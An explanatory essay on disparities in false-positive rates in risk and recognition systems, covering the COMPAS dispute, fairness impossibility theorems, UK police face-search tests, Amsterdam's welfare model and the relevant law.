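| Share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The gap in false-positive rates between black and white defendants is 21 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so chance cannot explain it. Kearns and colleagues weight a subgroup's disparity by its size. By their measure, the violation for black defendants is 0.031, about a quarter of the largest any subgroup could have had. This corresponds to about 224 more false positives than the overall rate of 32.3% would give. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the gap either. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

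ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for earlier offences, age, sex and whether the person went on to reoffend. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This doesn't establish that the software used race, because COMPAS scores come from a long questionnaire, and black and white defendants who match on those few factors may differ in their other answers.

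### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), responded by pointing to precision, the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, and the likelihood was about the same for both races. ProPublica's own table supports this, with 63% of flagged black defendants reoffending, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well within each race, putting two defendants of the same race in the right order 62.3% of the time if they were black and 62.5% if they were white.

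ProPublica responded that judges are the customers for COMPAS, and that the score looks very different to defendants wrongly marked as future criminals. It pointed out that COMPAS put 59% of black defendants in the higher-risk category. ProPublica's table gives 35% for white defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

Neither side had miscounted, because the two measures are tied together by the base rate p, the share of a group that has the trait. In a group of N people, pN have the trait, and the classifier flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false-negative rate. Those are the correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives

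$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups. If half of the first group has the trait, its false-positive rate (FPR) is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%. If 30% of the second group has it, the FPR is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 19%. A person without the trait is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though precision and the false-negative rate are the same in both.

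ProPublica's counts show how much each factor contributed in Broward County.

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders per non-reoffender | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| FPR (product of the three) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates accounts for most of the disparity. With white defendants' precision and false-negative rate, black defendants would still have had an FPR of about 38%. Precision, the measure Northpointe favoured, slightly reduces the gap because flags on black defendants were correct a little more often. The rest of the disparity arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, a difference that base rates alone do not require.

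### What the impossibility theorems prove

The identity implies Chouldechova's theorem that an imperfect classifier cannot equalise precision and both error rates when base rates differ. Precision and FPR can still both be equal across groups if the false-negative rates differ. If precision is 0.6 and the FPR is 20% in both of the groups above, the false-negative rate must be 70% in the group where half have the trait and 30% in the other. A court that imposed both conditions would therefore have to miss most reoffenders in the first group but less than a third in the second.

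Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group. People without the trait should have the same average score, m₀, in both groups. People with the trait should also have the same average score, m₁, in both. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

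$$p=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,m_0=p\,(1-m_1).$$

If the base rates differ, the same m₀ and m₁ can satisfy this equation in both groups only when m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and co-authors also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

The theorems don't determine which condition to give up. They also don't prove that a gap as large as the one in COMPAS was unavoidable, since a more accurate score could have had a smaller gap.

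### Later reanalyses of COMPAS

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's file included too many people who reoffended, because the reporters had not applied the two-year cut-off to them correctly. The mistake had gone largely unnoticed for three years. Correcting it lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The correction barely changes false-positive rates, because it removes extra reoffenders and those rates are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. If the extra reoffenders had scores like those of the other reoffenders, removing them would lower overall precision from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore left ProPublica's main finding intact but made COMPAS flags look more reliable than they were.

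In October 2026, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* reanalysed ProPublica's data and reported confidence bounds on precision for combinations of race, sex and age. Bounds on precision bear on Northpointe's defence, not on the false-positive gap. For black men under 25, precision was at least 7.95 points higher than for white defendants as a whole, at 90% confidence. For white women under 25, it was at least 15.4 points below the average for everyone flagged. A high score therefore predicted reoffending much less reliably for young white women, which a comparison by race alone conceals. In 2016, ProPublica had reported a related difference by sex, with 61% of high-risk men reoffending but only 47.5% of high-risk women.

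These bounds need some care. Each holds at 90% on its own, with no correction for the number of subgroups. The headline bound on the gap between black and white defendants, 2.51 points, also appears to treat white defendants' precision as known exactly. An ordinary normal approximation to ProPublica's counts gives 2.51 on that assumption. Allowing for sampling error among the 854 flagged white defendants lowers it to 1.3 points, or 0.6 at 95% confidence, which would no longer establish a violation of the one-point tolerance that the paper uses as an example. (The paper describes its 2,174 records as flagged defendants of both races, but 2,174 is the number of flagged black defendants alone in ProPublica's table.)

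Cherian and Candès's earlier audit of COMPAS found high false-positive rates mainly in groups under 25, meaning that young defendants who did not reoffend were at high risk of being flagged. The new bounds show how much this measure can differ from the share of flags that are correct, which was unusually high for young black men. A high base rate of reoffending can produce both results.

### Face searches on the Police National Database

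The clearest recent measurements by combinations of attributes come from tests of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the face-search software used by British police. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody pictures, according to the government's *Summary* of the tests. The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which, unlike ProPublica, had the software itself and knew its subjects' identities.

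The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 pictures with equal numbers from each combination of ethnicity and sex. In 3,914 searches the volunteer's own picture was absent, so any match above the threshold was false. The table gives FPRs at a threshold of 0.8. The last column shows how often the software missed the volunteer's picture in other searches, where it was present, at a stricter threshold of 0.9.

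| Group | Volunteers | FPR at 0.8 | Standard error (points) | Missed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 | 1.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 17.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 7.9% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 9.5% |

An audit by ethnicity alone would have reported a false-positive rate of 5.5% for black people, and one by sex alone 3.8% for women. Neither audit would have shown that the false positives among black volunteers were almost entirely confined to women. The laboratory did not correct for multiple tests. After a Bonferroni correction for its six comparisons of false-positive rates, the overall difference between men and women (p = 0.025) would no longer be statistically significant, but the difference between black women and black men (p < 0.001) still would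 be.

Sixty volunteers is a small sample for estimating the rate itself. Each appeared in several searches, and if one woman's face resembles someone in the database, most of her pictures may produce false matches. The standard error for black women is therefore about twice what it would be with the same number of independent searches, and a rough 95% interval for their rate is 5% to 15%.

The size-weighted violation depends heavily on who is being searched for. If every volunteer accounted for the same number of searches, black women would have a violation of about 0.011. If searches instead followed the mix of people police arrest, about 1% of whom are black women, the overall FPR would fall to about 0.55% and black women's violation to 0.0009, well below the stricter tolerance of 0.005 that Němeček and colleagues used. The software would pass, although a search for an unknown black woman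 would still produce a false positive one time in ten.

The mix of searches also affects which people in the database are wrongly suggested as matches. The laboratory calculated whose pictures would come top of the list in false matches at a looser threshold of 0.7, if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as those arrested. Asian men would make up 27% of those wrongly suggested, though they are 7% of those arrested. White men would make up 29%, though they are 69% of those arrested. Black women would make up 9%. The laboratory notes that the choice of people to search for can matter more than the software's own bias.

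Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but it shifted the disparity to missed matches. The software then missed 17% of black men and 1% of Asian men, and its overall miss rate rose from 1% to 8%. The government's *Summary* reports a success rate above 99% at the setting police use, which implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower on the laboratory's figures. At 0.7, 72% of searches for black women and 8% of searches for white men produced a false match.

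Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep the biased system, with its looser setting, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

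These rates were measured in a laboratory, and the rates in police use are probably different. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike, and security camera pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. But trained users look at every match before anyone acts on it. The laboratory did not test whether they catch false matches equally well for every group.

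### Whether a repair holds up in use

Cognitec responded that the police were using old software. Its marketing manager told Biometric Update that several later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the new software on the same volunteers and found a range of thresholds with no false matches and no misses in any group. Outside that range, the differences between groups were still smaller. At a threshold loose enough to give an overall FPR of 5%, only the differences by age were statistically significant.

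The true rate for black women could still be above zero, even though the test found no errors among 60 of them. If their roughly 590 searches were independent, the rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%. If the pictures of each woman succeed or fail together, the effective sample is 60 and the upper limit is about 5%. The laboratory also found the ideal thresholds using the same pictures on which it reported the perfect result. The government's *Summary* of this second test accordingly promises to monitor the service in use and change the settings if necessary.

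Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm used for retrospective searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, according to Bot Mutiny. Some investigators had also acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, which weakens the argument that human checks make the software's errors harmless.

Live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in the street, had a false-positive rate of 0.0003% when London police used it in 2024–25, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Of the 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were correct. The ten false alerts are too few to estimate separate rates for six combinations of ethnicity and sex, so the low overall rate doesn't show whether the rates differ between these groups. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias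 risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, and the developers closed this gap on old data by reweighting the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported the case in 2025. Some of the reversal may be chance, because a short pilot yields few false positives per group.

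*KAISEN* explains why audits of clinical risk models tend to concentrate on missed cases. A false alarm for hospital readmission wastes a nurse's visit, while a missed patient goes home without help. Missing a case of sepsis is also worse than a false alarm, because delayed treatment can kill. Predictions of death in hospital are different, because a false positive may prompt doctors to discuss limiting treatment with the family of a patient who would have survived. The intensity of end-of-life care already differs by race, and unequal false-positive rates could widen that disparity. *KAISEN* tests its audit only on synthetic patients, so it provides no false-positive rates for any hospital.

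### What a gap in false-positive rates shows

Corbett-Davies and Goel object in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that false-positive rates vary with the risks in a group. This holds even when the decision maker applies one threshold to everybody. In a simple example, two groups have 100 people each, an accurate model gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, and the decision maker flags anyone above 50%.

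| | At 60% risk | At 20% risk | Negatives | False positives | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 11% |

Two people with the same estimated risk always get the same decision, and precision is 60% in both groups. To raise group B's false-positive rate to 33%, the decision maker would have to flag 20 more people in that group who each have only a 20% risk, and 16 of them don't have the trait. To lower group A's rate to 11%, the decision maker would have to clear two-thirds of its high-risk members while flagging everyone in group B with the same risk. Either way, some people could object that they were treated differently from others with the same risk.

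Robert Long (2021) argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that equality of false-positive rates is morally irrelevant and does not measure fairness. A person wrongly flagged in group A is harmed by the error, but they would have been flagged on the same evidence in group B too. Group B's rate is lower because it has more low-risk people, and adding such people to group A would lower its rate without helping the person who was flagged.

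In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends the attention to errors. Hellman argues that equal precision ensures a score means the same thing for each group, which bears on what a judge should believe, but that fairness usually concerns what the judge does, where the distribution of mistakes matters. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS wrongly flagged 1.5 black defendants for each black reoffender it missed, but only 0.76 white defendants for each white reoffender it missed. Its errors therefore mostly disadvantaged black defendants and mostly benefited white ones.

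Critics can answer that this ratio also depends on the distribution of risk. In the example, the same threshold gives a ratio of 2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Hellman partly concedes this by treating an imbalance as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

I find the defenders' strongest point in what the estimated risks leave out.

Suppose that further questions would split the 50 people in group A with a 60% risk into 25 who are certain to have the trait and 25 whose risk is 20%. The average is still 60%, so the original model was calibrated, but a model that used the answers would flag only the first 25 and produce no false positives in group A. The original model wrongly flagged 20 people because its designer chose not to ask those questions. A common threshold treats people alike only with respect to the information the designer chose to collect, and a gap in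 false-positive rates can reveal that this information is worse for the members of one group who don't have the trait.

In their best reply, critics accept this but dispute the remedy. They argue that if the model lacks information, the designer should collect it, because forcing the rates to be equal adds no information and shifts the model's mistakes to other people. That is a good argument against using the constraint as an automatic repair, but a weaker one against measuring the gap, because without the measurement nobody would know where to look for missing information. Collecting better data also doesn't help people who are flagged before it arrives. For them, a court might reduce the harm of a false positive, for example by replacing detention with supervision.

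The critics' case is strong for COMPAS, where recorded reoffending differed by race, though those records count arrests and so have the labelling problems that affect any audit. It hardly applies to the face searches. Every search in the laboratory's false-positive test was for someone absent from the database, so different base rates could not have caused the gap. The software gave high similarity scores to pictures of two different black women more often than to pictures of two different white men, so a score of 0.8 was weaker evidence of a match for black women. An audit would therefore find a disparity whether it compared precision or false-positive rates.

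### What the law requires

No British, EU or US law governing systems like these appears to require equal false-positive rates. The legal duties concern procedure, justification or other statistics.

The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to equality when they carry out their functions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty requires public bodies to investigate and consider such bias, but it does not set a maximum gap in false-positive rates. The Act separately prohibits indirect discrimination, where a practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A measured gap in false-positive rates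 could be evidence of such a disadvantage, but a court would still have to consider whether the practice was justified.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring group error rates. Its provisions on high-risk systems require an examination of data for bias and technical documentation that includes accuracy for the specific groups on which the system is meant to be used. They do not require equal accuracy across those groups or single out false positives.

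New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit and publish the results. The audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and the groups include combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The rules set no minimum ratio. Selection rates are easier to obtain than false-positive rates, because an employer knows whom a tool selected but rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

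Britain's rules on police use of facial recognition may soon become more specific. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new legislation and an independent watchdog to oversee current and future technologies.
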